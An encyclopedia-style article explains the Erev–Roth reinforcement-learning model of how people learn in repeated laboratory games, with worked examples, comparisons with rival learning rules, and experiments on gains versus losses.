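# The Erev–Roth model of reinforcement learning in experimental games

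## Games in the laboratory and learning from reward

The Erev–Roth model, named after the psychologist Ido Erev and the economist Alvin Roth, is a family of learning rules that describe how people change their behaviour as they play the same game many times. It applies a learning rule from experimental psychology to questions from game theory. A player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to the payoffs it has earned so far, and forms no beliefs about what the other players will do. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared such rules with laboratory play in a bargaining game, a market game and a public-goods game. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, then tested them on all the experiments they could locate with a hundred or more rounds of a game in which equilibrium theory predicts that players choose at random.

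### Repeated games and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. In a repeated laboratory game, people play the same game for many rounds, learn something about the result after each round, and usually keep the money they win. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) starts the history of these experiments in January 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood at the RAND Corporation had two people play a game with two choices each a hundred times for pennies. Whatever the other player did, Row, who picked the row of the payoff table, earned more with her second choice, and Column earned more with his first. Those choices would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents over the hundred rounds. If both had always made their other choice, Row would have earned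 50 cents and Column a dollar. In the pair whose play Flood reported in detail, Row earned 40 cents and Column 65.

Row's second choice and Column's first form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies at which no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. Dresher and Flood took their result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play such equilibria. John Nash, who had devised the concept, objected that a hundred rounds against the same partner amount to one large game, in which each player can respond to what the other did earlier. He suggested rotating the opponents. He made an exception for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because their rounds can be treated as independent. Much of the later evidence on learning relies on this exception, because experimenters have kept pairs together for hundreds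 of rounds of zero-sum games and compared their play with the equilibrium of a single round.

In the equilibrium of the 1950 game, each player has a pure strategy, meaning one definite choice. Some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) drew games at random and had pairs of people play each for 500 rounds. In every round, each player had a chance of winning 4 cents that depended on both players' choices. The two chances always added up to 100%, so the table for one of these games gives only Row's chance of winning.

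| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 69% | 5% |
| Row plays B | 13% | 33% |

If both play A, Column gains by switching to B. Row then gains by switching to B as well, after which Column gains by returning to A, and then Row does too. No pair of definite choices is stable, so the game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where each player chooses between A and B at random with fixed probabilities.

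To find the mixed equilibrium, let Column play A with probability *c*. Row's chance of winning is 69*c* + 5(1 − *c*) per cent if she plays A and 13*c* + 33(1 − *c*) per cent if she plays B. These are equal when 84*c* = 28, so *c* = 1/3. Let Row play A with probability *r*. Her chance of winning is 69*r* + 13(1 − *r*) per cent if Column plays A and 5*r* + 33(1 − *r*) per cent if he plays B. These are equal when 84*r* = 20, so *r* = 5/21, or about 24%. At this equilibrium, Row wins about 26.3% of the rounds.

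This is a demanding prediction about people. If Column plays A a third of the time, Row wins 26.3% of rounds whether she always plays A, always plays B, or mixes the two, so she gains nothing by playing A with probability 5/21. Column likewise gains nothing by playing A with probability 1/3 when Row plays her equilibrium mixture. Erev and colleagues point out that this makes mixed equilibrium a hard behavioural test as well as a theoretically difficult case. A player has an incentive to prefer one action only when the other player departs from equilibrium, and that incentive can be small. If Column plays A one time in five, B wins for Row in 29% of rounds and A in only 17.8%, a difference worth less than half a cent per round. In the nine pairs who played this game, Column did choose A in 20% of rounds on average, and Row chose it in about 32%.

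Even correct averages would not show that players were randomising. A Row player who chose A for the first 119 rounds and B for the remaining 381 would match the predicted frequency almost exactly without randomising. Erev and colleagues used the more lenient standard of how well a theory predicted the proportion of each choice.

For games in which players move in turn, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the demand; after a rejection both get nothing. Roth and Erev used a simplified version with ten units to divide and demands in whole numbers from 1 to 9. If the responder plans to reject any demand above 5, the proposer's best reply is to demand 5. The responder never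 has to carry out the threat, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because a responder who faced a demand of 9 would lose a unit by rejecting it. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the simplified game, the proposer demands 9 and the responder accepts.

### Two regularities of learning

Equilibrium concepts do not describe how players reach an equilibrium. Roth and Erev wanted a learning rule consistent with what psychologists had observed most reliably in people and animals, so they started from two regularities. The first is the law of effect, which dates to Edward Thorndike's work of 1898 and holds that choices that have led to good outcomes become more likely. The second is the power law of practice, which Roth and Erev trace to 1936 and which holds that learning is fast at first and then slows.

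The power law is named after its formula, *T* = *aP*^(−*b*), where *T* is the time a person takes on the *P*th attempt at a task, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. With *b* = 0.5, a task that takes 100 seconds on the first attempt takes 50 on the fourth and 25 on the sixteenth. Each further attempt removes a smaller proportion of the remaining time. Early studies consistently favoured this curve, but they usually averaged over participants, so they are weaker evidence about any single learner. The formula describes speed, and Roth and Erev borrowed only its shape. In their model, a payoff of a given size changes a beginner's choices more than those of a player with a long history of payoffs.

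### Learning models before 1995

Psychologists had been modeling the law of effect mathematically since the middle of the twentieth century. Suppes and Atkinson (1959), in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*, date the start of this work to a 1950 article by William Estes, which treated learning as a random process. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller soon followed with models in which the outcome of each trial directly changes the probabilities of the next choice.

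Flood soon applied such models to games. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* (1952), he took a Bush–Mosteller model with values estimated from experiments on rats, called it the "stat-rat", and had it play against people. He defined the problem for a player who knows how many choices she has, an upper limit on the payoff, and her own past choices and what she received for them. Players in the Erev–Roth model learn from the same kind of record. Flood ran three short trials of zero-sum games with three choices per player, without showing the human players the payoffs. The stat-rat won 13 of 19 rounds against one person, 20 of 25 against another and 10 of 20 against the last. Flood considered the numbers too small for any quantitative conclusion.

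The philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Richard Atkinson made games a regular subject for learning theory. Atkinson and Suppes (1958), in *An Analysis of Two-Person Game Situations in Terms of Statistical Learning Theory*, extended Estes's approach to two-person zero-sum games, and their monograph also covered other games, including some for three players. In their theory, a learner encounters a stimulus, makes whichever response she currently associates with it, and then finds out which response was correct. With a fixed probability θ, she then associates the stimulus with the correct response; otherwise nothing changes. Suppes and Atkinson withheld the payoff table from their subjects, and in some experiments did not tell them that another person was involved. They wanted to stay close to conditions in which learning theory had already succeeded. They thought game theory was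 meant to recommend behaviour, not to predict it. They also reported problems when experiments came very close to real games, with subjects informed about the payoffs and playing for money.

Theories of this type ran into trouble with a simple guessing task. On every trial one of two events occurs, the common one with probability 0.7, and the subject guesses which it will be. If *p* is the probability of guessing the common event on one trial, the theory gives an average of (1 − θ)*p* + 0.7θ for the next. Whatever the value of θ, *p* settles at 0.7. Subjects should therefore end up guessing the common event 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor policy because it gives a correct guess on only 58% of trials, while always guessing the common event gives one on 70%.

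The early data nevertheless agreed with it. According to Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), in *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, people tend to match probabilities after 100 or 200 trials. But Ward Edwards found in 1961 that with longer experience they move slowly towards the better policy, and Sidney Siegel and colleagues found in 1964 that high payoffs speed up the process. *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* describes a similar shift with practice, in a task that measured how people divided their attention. The equation above allows no further movement once *p* has reached 0.7, and it does not include the size of the payoff.

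Erev and colleagues describe the resulting loss of interest as the second of two stages. First, psychologists showed that people in simple games do not play the equilibrium, and proposed learning models that the same small experiments could not reject. Then larger and more varied data sets led researchers to reject the learning models too.

The idea that the Erev–Roth model eventually used came from work on pigeons. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein let pigeons choose between two sources of food, each of which delivered it at irregular intervals. The share of choices that went to each source matched the share of food that the bird had obtained there:

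P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

Here P is the frequency of choosing an option and R is the total reward from it. A pigeon that has received 60 rewards from A and 20 from B would choose A three times in four.

Despite its name, this matching law does not imply probability matching, as Bereby-Meyer and Erev note. A person who guesses the common event on 70% of trials in the task above earns about 49 rewards per 100 trials from those guesses and 9 from the others. By the matching law, she should guess the common event 49/58 of the time, or 84%. As she guesses it more often, it yields a still larger share of her rewards. A learner who follows the law therefore drifts past 70% towards always making the better guess, which is the direction Edwards observed. However, following the law does not lead to good choices in every setting. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*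 constructs a task in which the chance of reward depends on both the previous choice and the current one. In that task, matching earns an average of 0.25 per choice, while the best policy that ignores past choices earns 0.45.

In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley proposed a learning rule based on accumulated payoffs as an approximation to the course of evolution, and Roth and Erev later adopted it as their basic model. Economists were also drawing on older work in psychology by then, and John Cross applied the Bush–Mosteller model to economic behaviour in a 1983 book. In the early 1990s Brian Arthur reported that a close relative of Harley's rule fitted Bush and Mosteller's published choice data well. Arthur's version obeys the law of effect, but it keeps the speed of learning constant and so does not obey the power law of practice.

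By then, researchers were also changing how they judged theories. In 1987 Barry O'Neill reported an experiment in which play seemed to follow a mixed equilibrium closely. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the equilibrium statistically. O'Neill replied that a theory can be close without being exactly correct. With enough data one can reject any simple model of behaviour, including a learning model, so it is more useful to compare the sizes of the models' errors. Economists' interest in learning revived in the 1990s, when Roth and Erev showed that one simple rule could follow behaviour in several quite different games, and Erev and Roth found that even a one-parameter version predicted play better than equilibrium did.

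### Learning from rewards and learning from beliefs

Economists already had another account of how players might learn, called fictitious play. The player counts the opponent's past choices, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next choice, and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. Bereby-Meyer and Erev compare such a player to a naive statistician. The estimates would be sound in an unchanging environment, but in a game the opponent is also learning, so the probabilities can change.

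The two kinds of learner can favor different actions after the same history. Suppose that in ten rounds of the game in the table, Column has played A four times, and Row has won once with A and twice with B. Under fictitious play, Row believes that Column will play A with probability 0.4. She calculates a 30.6% chance of winning with A and 25% with B, so she plays A. If she instead chooses in proportion to her winnings, 4 cents from A and 8 cents from B, she plays A with probability one third.

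Fictitious play requires a player to know her own payoff for every combination of strategies and to observe which strategies her opponent used. A reward learner needs to know only her own choices and the payoffs she received. Roth and Erev excluded fictitious play from their 1995 study because of these information requirements. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose demand is rejected does not learn which other demands the responder would have accepted, so she never observes the responder's full strategy.

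Players who learn by forming beliefs may not reach equilibrium, even with full information. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game outside that class in which it does not. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, studied this difference in the laboratory using two versions of rock-paper-scissors, one whose mixed equilibrium is stable under learning and one whose equilibrium is unstable.

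In many experiments, players have the information that fictitious play requires. Participants in the study by Erev and colleagues knew the winning probabilities and saw the opponent's choice after every round, so a rule based on rewards alone ignores information they had. Roth and Erev allowed that beliefs might play "even an essential role", but left them out of the model because the data do not show what players believe at the start or how they revise those beliefs, and they preferred not to give each individual unobservable parameters.

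## The basic model: propensities, choice and updating

In the basic model, each of a player's strategies has a propensity, a positive number that measures how strongly she leans towards it. Her propensities determine her choice probabilities, and her payoffs change her propensities. Roth and Erev write q_k(t) for the propensity of strategy *k* before round *t*. A round then has three steps:

1. The player chooses strategy *k* with probability p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σq_j(t), where the sum runs over all her strategies.
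2. She receives a payoff *x*.
3. She adds *x* to the propensity of the strategy she has just played, so that q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x. Her other propensities stay the same.

In the game with a mixed equilibrium described above, Row earns 4 cents for a win and nothing for a loss. If she starts with a propensity of 5 for A and 5 for B, she plays each with probability 0.50. If she plays A and wins, A's propensity rises to 9 and B's stays at 5, so she plays A in the next round with probability 9/14, or about 0.64. If she loses, her propensities don't change. After one win with A and two with B, her propensities are 9 and 13, and she plays A with probability 9/22, or about 0.41. The order of the three wins makes no difference, because a propensity is its starting value plus everything the strategy has earned.

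The model thus produces the law of effect, though in a slightly odd form. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games: A Simple Dynamic Model of Choice*, point out that every action a player takes becomes more likely. If A always pays 4 and B always pays 1, a player who starts with propensities of 5 and 5 and chooses B will choose it next time with probability 6/11, or 0.55, even though it is the worse strategy. Averaged over both possible first choices, the probability of A still rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 after one round, but only because A's payoff adds more to its propensity than B's does. The basic model has no punishment, so a strategy becomes less likely only when another one earns something.

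Propensities belong to complete strategies, which matters in games where players move in turn. In Roth and Erev's simplified ultimatum game, a responder's strategy is the largest demand she will accept. If she will accept up to 8 and the proposer demands 7, she earns 3, and her propensity for "up to 8" rises by 3. The strategies "up to 7" and "up to 9" would also have earned her 3, but their propensities do not change.

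### Why learning slows down

Let S(t) be the sum of a player's propensities before round *t*. A little algebra turns the update into a statement about probabilities. If she plays *k* and earns *x*, then

p_k(t + 1) = p_k(t) + w[1 − p_k(t)], where w = x / [S(t) + x],

and the probability of every other strategy shrinks by the factor 1 − *w*. The strategy she played therefore covers a fraction *w* of its remaining distance to certainty. Every payoff she receives also goes into S(t), so the same payoff has a smaller *w* later on. If Row starts with propensities that sum to 10 and wins 4 cents every time, *w* is 0.29 in round 1, 0.07 in round 11 and 0.01 in round 101. Her learning curve is steep and then flat, which is the shape that Roth and Erev took from the power law of practice.

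The ratios of the starting propensities determine how the player behaves in the first round, and their sum, the initial strength S(1), determines how quickly she moves away from that behaviour. With propensities of 50 and 50 instead of 5 and 5, Row still begins at 0.50, but a payoff of 4 takes her only to 54/104, or about 0.52. Roth and Erev mostly used an S(1) of 10, of the same order as the payoffs in their games. They also briefly tried 100 and saw slower early learning but no other difference. The effect of S(1) fades as payoffs accumulate. Once a player has earned 1,000 units, the two starting values give sums of 1,010 and 1,100, so her next payoff has nearly the same effect in either case.

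An S(1) of 10 is large if payoffs are in dollars and small if they are in cents. Bereby-Meyer and Erev therefore divide S(1) by the average reinforcement a player would receive from choosing at random. A value of 9 then means that a player's initial propensities carry as much weight as nine rounds of average experience. In the one-parameter version of the model, all strategies start with equal propensities and only S(1) is estimated.

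Learning can start slowly and then speed up. In *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wechsler, Shearer and Erk apply the rule, which they call the Harley–Roth–Erev formula, to speakers who decide whether to join two words into a phrase. A speaker's propensities are counts of the phrases she has heard, sorted by the message each one conveyed. Wechsler, Shearer and Erk add a constant α to the denominator, which leaves some probability that the speaker does not use the phrase. If she has heard one phrase for each of two messages and α is 18, she uses the phrase with probability 1/20. Most early trials therefore leave the counts unchanged, and learning speeds up only after some phrases have accumulated.

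### The urn

Mathematicians find it convenient to picture the basic model as an urn. Suppose it starts with 5 red balls for strategy A and 5 blue balls for strategy B. The player draws a ball at random, plays the strategy of that colour, and returns the ball. The player then adds balls of the same colour in proportion to the payoff, so that a payoff of 4 adds four balls. The share of red balls is always the probability of playing A. S(1) is the number of balls in the urn at the start. Learning slows as the urn fills because a few new balls change the mix less when there are already many.

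In *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Hopkins and Posch found the same scheme in medical statistics. In 1998 Durham and colleagues proposed using an urn of coloured balls to assign patients to treatments in a clinical trial. Each new patient gets the treatment matching the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. A success adds one ball of that colour, and a failure adds none. This is the basic model with a single player and payoffs of 1 and 0.

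A player can also have several urns, one for each situation she may face. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), a sender observes one of several states and draws a signal from the urn for that state. A receiver then draws an act from the urn for that signal. If the act matches the state, each adds a ball to the urn they used. Experience in one situation therefore does not affect choices in another, whereas Roth and Erev's responder has a single set of propensities for her complete plans.

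The urn also illustrates how much early luck can matter. If every strategy always earns the same amount, the process is Pólya's urn, a standard object in probability theory. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, note that it can settle at any mixture. Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one ball per round. After 98 rounds it holds 100 balls, and every division from 1 red and 99 blue to 99 red and 1 blue is equally likely. With ten balls of each colour at the start, the eventual share of red has a standard deviation of only about 11 percentage points around one half. So a small S(1) speeds up learning and also makes players who began alike end up further apart. When the strategies earn different amounts, luck matters less in the long run.

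### Bush–Mosteller and Arthur

The Bush–Mosteller rule has no propensities, and John Cross's version of it is the easiest to set beside the basic model. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives it, a player who chooses *k* and receives a payoff *x* between 0 and 1 makes the changes

p_k → p_k + αx(1 − p_k) and p_j → p_j − αx·p_j for every other strategy *j*,

where α is a fixed learning rate. This has the same form as the basic model's update in probabilities, with αx in place of x / [S(t) + x]. The whole difference lies in the weight, which does not depend on how much experience the player has.

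Bush and Mosteller called this property independence of path. Two players with the same current probabilities respond identically to a payoff, even if one is a beginner and the other has played a thousand rounds. If α is set so that a win takes a beginner from 0.50 to 0.64, as in the basic model with propensities of 5 and 5, then under Cross's rule the same win also takes a player who has earned 400 cents over many rounds from 0.50 to 0.64. In the basic model, it takes her only to about 0.505. The name is a little misleading, because the order of events does affect a Bush–Mosteller learner's probabilities, with more recent wins counting for more. With a weight of 0.2, a win with A followed by a win with B takes her probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.48. If the wins come in the opposite order, she ends at 0.52.

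A constant weight can also lock a player into one strategy. Suppose that she starts with a 0.50 probability of choosing strategy B, and that B always carries a weight of 0.2. If she chooses B every time, her probability of choosing it rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.68, 0.74 and so on. It approaches 1 so quickly that the product of the whole infinite sequence, which is her chance of always choosing B, is about 0.05. About one player in twenty would therefore play B for ever and never find out whether A pays more. In the basic model the corresponding product is zero, because the probability of the neglected strategy falls too slowly for her to avoid it indefinitely. Hopkins and Posch credit Brian Arthur with the general result for single decision makers that, with a constant step size, any inferior action has some chance of becoming the only one chosen.

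In Arthur's own rule, from *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents*, the player first adds her payoff to the propensity of the strategy she chose, as in the basic model. She then multiplies all her propensities by a common factor, so that they sum to a number fixed in advance. The rescaling does not change her current probabilities, since the ratios between propensities stay the same, but it determines how much her next payoff will change them.

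There are two versions of this rule. Roth and Erev describe one that keeps the sum the same after every round, so the speed of learning stays constant. If the sum is 10, propensities of 9 and 5 become 6.43 and 3.57, and a second payoff of 4 raises the probability from 0.64 to 0.74. Hopkins and Posch analyse one in which the sum rises by a fixed amount *C* each round. With *C* = 10, the propensities become 12.86 and 7.14, and the second payoff raises the probability only to 0.70. In the basic model, the probability after the second payoff is 13/18, or 0.72.

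The table gives the weight on the strategy just played when a player earns 4 in every round, with the parameters set so that all four rules start alike.

| Rule | Weight | Round 1 | Round 11 | Round 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | x / [S(t) + x] | 0.286 | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| Cross's version of Bush–Mosteller | αx | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Arthur, constant sum | x / (C + x) | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
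| Arthur, growing sum | x / (Ct + x) | 0.286 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

Learning curves flatten under both Arthur's growing-sum rule and the basic model, but the slowdown depends only on the number of rounds in Arthur's rule and on the player's accumulated earnings in the basic model. In round 101 of the basic model, a payoff of 4 has a weight of 0.010 for someone who has been earning 4 a round and 0.005 for someone who has been earning 8. Two people in the same game can therefore learn at different speeds because one role pays better.

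Some evidence from outside game theory favors accumulation over a constant step. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* cites work by Busemeyer and Stout, who compared several models of the decisions of people with Huntington's disease. One model was similar to the constant-step learning models and another was of the Erev–Roth type, which consistently fitted best. However, people with Huntington's disease are a special population, and the survey describes results on learning models as mixed, with models that fit one experiment often failing on the next.

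### Proportional and exponential choice

Nothing forces a modeller who adds up payoffs to choose in proportion to the totals. R. Duncan Luce separated the two questions in 1959, and later researchers have often kept something like the basic update while changing the choice rule. The usual replacement is the exponential rule, also called logit or softmax:

p_k(t) = exp[λq_k(t)] / Σexp[λq_j(t)].

The parameter λ determines how strongly choices respond to propensities. At λ = 0 the player chooses every strategy equally often, and at a very high λ she almost always picks the one with the highest propensity. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, give this choice rule as an example of one that suits their model, and it remains common in theoretical work, such as *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026).

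Choice probabilities depend on the ratio between propensities under the proportional rule and on the difference between them under the exponential rule. The table shows the probability of choosing A under each rule, with λ = 0.1.

| Propensities of A and B | Proportional | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 90 and 50 (ten times as large) | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 109 and 105 (100 higher) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
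| −1 and 5 | undefined | 0.35 |

Changing the unit of payment from dollars to dimes therefore has no effect on a proportional chooser if her initial propensities are scaled up too. If they stay at 5 and 5 while a payoff of 4 becomes 40, her probability of choosing the rewarded option rises to 45/50, or 0.90. Under the exponential rule, multiplying all propensities by ten is the same as multiplying λ by ten. This fits poorly with Myers and colleagues' 1963 finding that paying people ten times as much for correct guesses changed their speed of learning only slightly. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) met this problem when they tried an exponential model in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, and they addressed it by dividing each propensity by a running measure of how much the payoffs varied.

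The last row of the table is the main reason for using the exponential rule. If Row holds propensities of 5 and 5 and loses 6 with A, the proportional formula gives A a probability of −1/4 and B a probability of 5/4. The basic model therefore applies only where no payoff is negative, or where the modeller first subtracts the smallest possible payoff. Exponentials are always positive, so a loss makes a strategy less likely without making its probability negative. Any increasing function that is always positive would also work. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026), which studies players who repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, uses a general function of this kind and lets propensities fall without limit.

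Under the exponential rule, the learning curve no longer flattens automatically. When a strategy earns 4, the odds of choosing it rise by the same factor, exp(0.4) or 1.49, in round 1,000 as in round 1. A modeller can restore the slowdown by changing the update. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth made a propensity the average of a strategy's payoffs instead of their total, since one more observation changes an average of many payoffs very little. But then choices settle at a level that λ determines and never move beyond it, however long the player continues. In the guessing task described earlier, with the common event at 70% and 4 points for a correct guess, a player with λ = 0.5 eventually guesses the common event 69% of the time, and one with λ = 2 does so 96% of the time.

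The case for proportional choice is mostly empirical. According to the survey of reinforcement processes, Erev and Roth offer little philosophical justification for it. Bereby-Meyer and Erev defend it on the ground that, when payoffs are gains, choice probabilities track shares of accumulated reward almost linearly, as they did for Herrnstein's pigeons. They also cite Fang-Fang Tang, who in 1996 applied an exponential rule to discounted totals in games without negative payoffs. His model had one more parameter than the basic model and did not predict significantly better. For such games there seems to be little reason to prefer the exponential rule, but the choice between the rules starts to matter when payoffs include losses.

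### What the player need not know

The basic model uses only a player's own choices and payoffs, so she need not know her opponent's payoffs or choices, or even that she has an opponent. The formulas are the same for a game and for a choice between two slot machines. She does need to know the lowest possible payoff when the model subtracts it, but Bereby-Meyer and Erev suggest that people could learn this in the first few trials.

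Suppes and Atkinson ran one of their games in two forms, with 20 pairs of players in each. Players knew the payoff table in one form but not in the other. Roth and Erev note that the basic model does not let a player use this extra information. For the same starting propensities, it therefore makes identical predictions for both forms.

In their 1999 experiments, Erev and colleagues gave some people only the information that a reinforcement learner uses. Eighteen participants, nine in each of two payoff conditions, chose between two keys 550 times and saw only their payoffs. In 50 randomly scattered trials, both keys paid zero. Another group faced the same payoffs but knew that they were guessing colours and that some trials had no correct answer. The two groups behaved similarly, and the people with minimal information seemed able to disregard the zeros without knowing that those trials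 were irrelevant. In the condition where the other payoffs were 2 and 6, these trials also have no effect in the basic model, because adding zero leaves every propensity unchanged.

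## What counts as a reward: zero points, losses and noise

The basic model uses the payoff itself as the reinforcement, so its predictions depend on where the experimenter sets the zero point. Losses can make propensities negative, and choosing in proportion to them may then no longer give valid probabilities.

### Subtracting the smallest payoff

The 1998 version of the model removes both problems with one subtraction. As Bereby-Meyer and Erev write it, the reinforcement is

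R(x) = x − x_min,

where x_min is the smallest payoff the player could receive. In a game that pays 4, 1 or −6, the reinforcements are 10, 7 and 0.

To see how much the zero point matters, suppose strategy A always pays 2 more than B, and a player starts with a propensity of 5 for each strategy and has played each twenty times. The table gives her probability of choosing A next.

| Payoffs of A and B | Payoff used as reinforcement | Smallest payoff subtracted |
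|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 104 and 102 | 0.505 | 0.90 |
| −2 and −4 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

Without the subtraction, the propensities in the first row have grown to 85 and 45, and those in the second to 2,085 and 2,045. The speed of learning depends on the ratio between the payoffs. A payoff of 4 reinforces twice as strongly as a payoff of 2, but 104 reinforces only 2% more strongly than 102. The 0.32 in the last row is an artefact, because both propensities are negative (−35 and −75) and dividing each by their sum favours the worse strategy. Subtracting the minimum turns all three pairs of payoffs into 2 and 0.

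Subtracting the smallest possible payoff can distort learning, because that payoff may be in a cell of the payoff table that the players never reach. If such a cell holds −100, payoffs of 4 and 2 become reinforcements of 104 and 102, which are so nearly equal that learning almost stops.

### Guessing for gains and guessing for losses

Once the model subtracts the minimum payoff, adding the same amount to every payoff should not change behaviour. Bereby-Meyer and Erev tested this with the guessing task described earlier, in which one of two events occurs on 70% of trials. Forty-two students at the Technion in Haifa guessed 500 times which of two colours would appear. One group of 14 earned 4 points for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. A second group earned 2 points for a correct guess and lost 2 for a wrong one. The third earned nothing for a correct guess and lost 4 for a wrong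 one. The groups started with 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 points respectively, so the same number of correct guesses gave the same final total in every group.

The students who could only gain chose the common colour significantly less often than those in either of the other groups, and those two groups did not differ reliably from each other. People who stood to lose guessed better, although the task and their total earnings were the same.

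This helps reconcile two earlier findings. In 1959 Siegel and Goldstein found that people learned faster when they won or lost 5 than when they won 5 or nothing, and attributed this to the larger gap between the payoffs for being right and being wrong. But Myers and colleagues increased payoffs tenfold, which widened the gap much more, and found little effect. The two findings are consistent if the sign of the payoff matters more than the size of the gap.

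### A reference point that moves

Psychologists had long known that a reward can turn into a disappointment. In 1928 Tinklepaugh trained some monkeys with bananas and others with lettuce, and both learned quickly. When a monkey used to bananas got lettuce instead, its accuracy fell rapidly. Erev and Roth had already built this idea into a second correction for losses in 1996. The player compares each payoff with a reference point, ρ, which follows her experience. With two strategies, a round goes as follows:

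1. The player chooses in proportion to her propensities and receives a payoff *x*.
2. The reinforcement is R = x − ρ(t). If it is negative, it acts as a punishment.
3. Every propensity shrinks by a small fraction φ, the forgetting parameter. The strategy she played then gains (1 − ε)R and the other gains εR, where ε is the experimentation parameter.
4. If a propensity would fall below a tiny positive number, it takes that number instead.
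5. The reference point moves part of the way towards the payoff: ρ(t + 1) = ρ(t) + w[x − ρ(t)]. The weight *w* is 0.01 after a payoff at or above the reference point and 0.02 after one below it.

Erev and Roth set the initial reference point at zero, ε at 0.2 and φ at 0.001. Suppose a player with propensities of 3 and 3 guesses the common colour. If a correct guess earns 2 and a wrong one loses 2, a correct guess raises her probability of repeating it from 0.50 to about 0.57, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.35. If the payoffs are 4 and 0 instead, a correct guess raises it to 0.62, and a wrong one leaves it at 0.50.

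That first win is larger for the player who can only gain, but she learns more slowly over many rounds. At the initial reference point, her average reinforcement per guess is 2.8 for the common colour and 1.2 for the rare one, so both propensities grow. For the player who can win or lose 2, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so guessing the rare colour lowers its propensity on average. This second player's propensities also have a smaller sum, which gives later reinforcements more weight.

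The reference point corrects for this only slowly. If a player in the 4-or-0 task always guesses the common colour, the reference point settles around 2.15, but it takes about 50 rounds to get halfway there. By then she has built up large propensities for both colours.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev compared this rule with six others. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for the share of guesses that went to the common colour in each block of 100 trials. These errors are converted from their mean squared deviations. A dash means no earlier parameter estimates existed.

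| Model | Parameters from earlier studies | Parameters fitted to this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Smallest payoff subtracted | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| Camerer and Ho's mixture of reward and belief learning | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| Fictitious play with a choice rule based on the normal curve | – | 5.0 |
| Fictitious play with exponential choice | – | 5.6 |
| Discounted totals with exponential choice | 31.6 | 12.7 |
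| James March's version of Bush–Mosteller | 20.0 | 16.4 |

With parameters from earlier work, the reference-point model predicted these students' behavior better than any rival model did, even after the rivals were fitted to the data. None of the fitted rivals reproduced the difference between the groups. March's version predicted the opposite, with the fastest learning in the group that could only gain.

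The comparison assumes that a model's parameters stay the same when the payoffs change. Bereby-Meyer and Erev acknowledge that the other models could explain the results if losses changed those models' parameters. They also found much larger differences between students than the reference-point model produced, probably because the model gave everyone the same parameters.

### The effect disappears far from zero

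Erev and colleagues returned to the question in 1999 and first tested whether the effect also occurs in games. In 1992 Rapoport and Boebel had added a constant to the payoffs of a game with five strategies per player and found no significant change, but their participants played only 120 rounds. Erev and colleagues had 28 pairs of students play a two-strategy game for 500 rounds without seeing the payoff table. Half the pairs played for 1 point or nothing, and the others won or lost half a point.

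For each player, they calculated how often she chose the action that had so far paid more on average. This happened in 63.2% of rounds when players could only gain and 67.9% when they could lose. The difference is in the same direction as in the guessing experiment, but the evidence is weak, because a *t* value of 2.0 with 26 degrees of freedom is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Faster learning did not always bring play closer to equilibrium. In one of the two roles, the players who could lose initially moved further away from it.

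A larger constant exposes a flaw in the reference-point model. Suppose that a correct guess pays 104 and a wrong one pays 100. The reference point starts at zero and moves 1% of the way towards the latest payoff each round, so it takes about 390 rounds to reach 100 if the player guesses at random. Until then, wrong guesses are reinforced almost as strongly as correct ones. By the time wrong guesses start to count as punishments, the player's propensities add up to more than 7,000, and a reinforcement of a few points hardly changes them. Erev and colleagues point out that the model would learn slowly even if the same colour were correct every time.

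They tested a milder version with 28 more students. One group earned 6 for a correct guess and 2 for a wrong one, and the other lost 2 for a correct guess and 6 for a wrong one. The model predicted a large difference between the groups, but the students who lost on every trial learned at the same rate as those who gained on every trial. Both groups learned about as slowly as the earlier students who had played for 4 or 0, and more slowly than those who had played for 2 or −2, or for 0 or −4.

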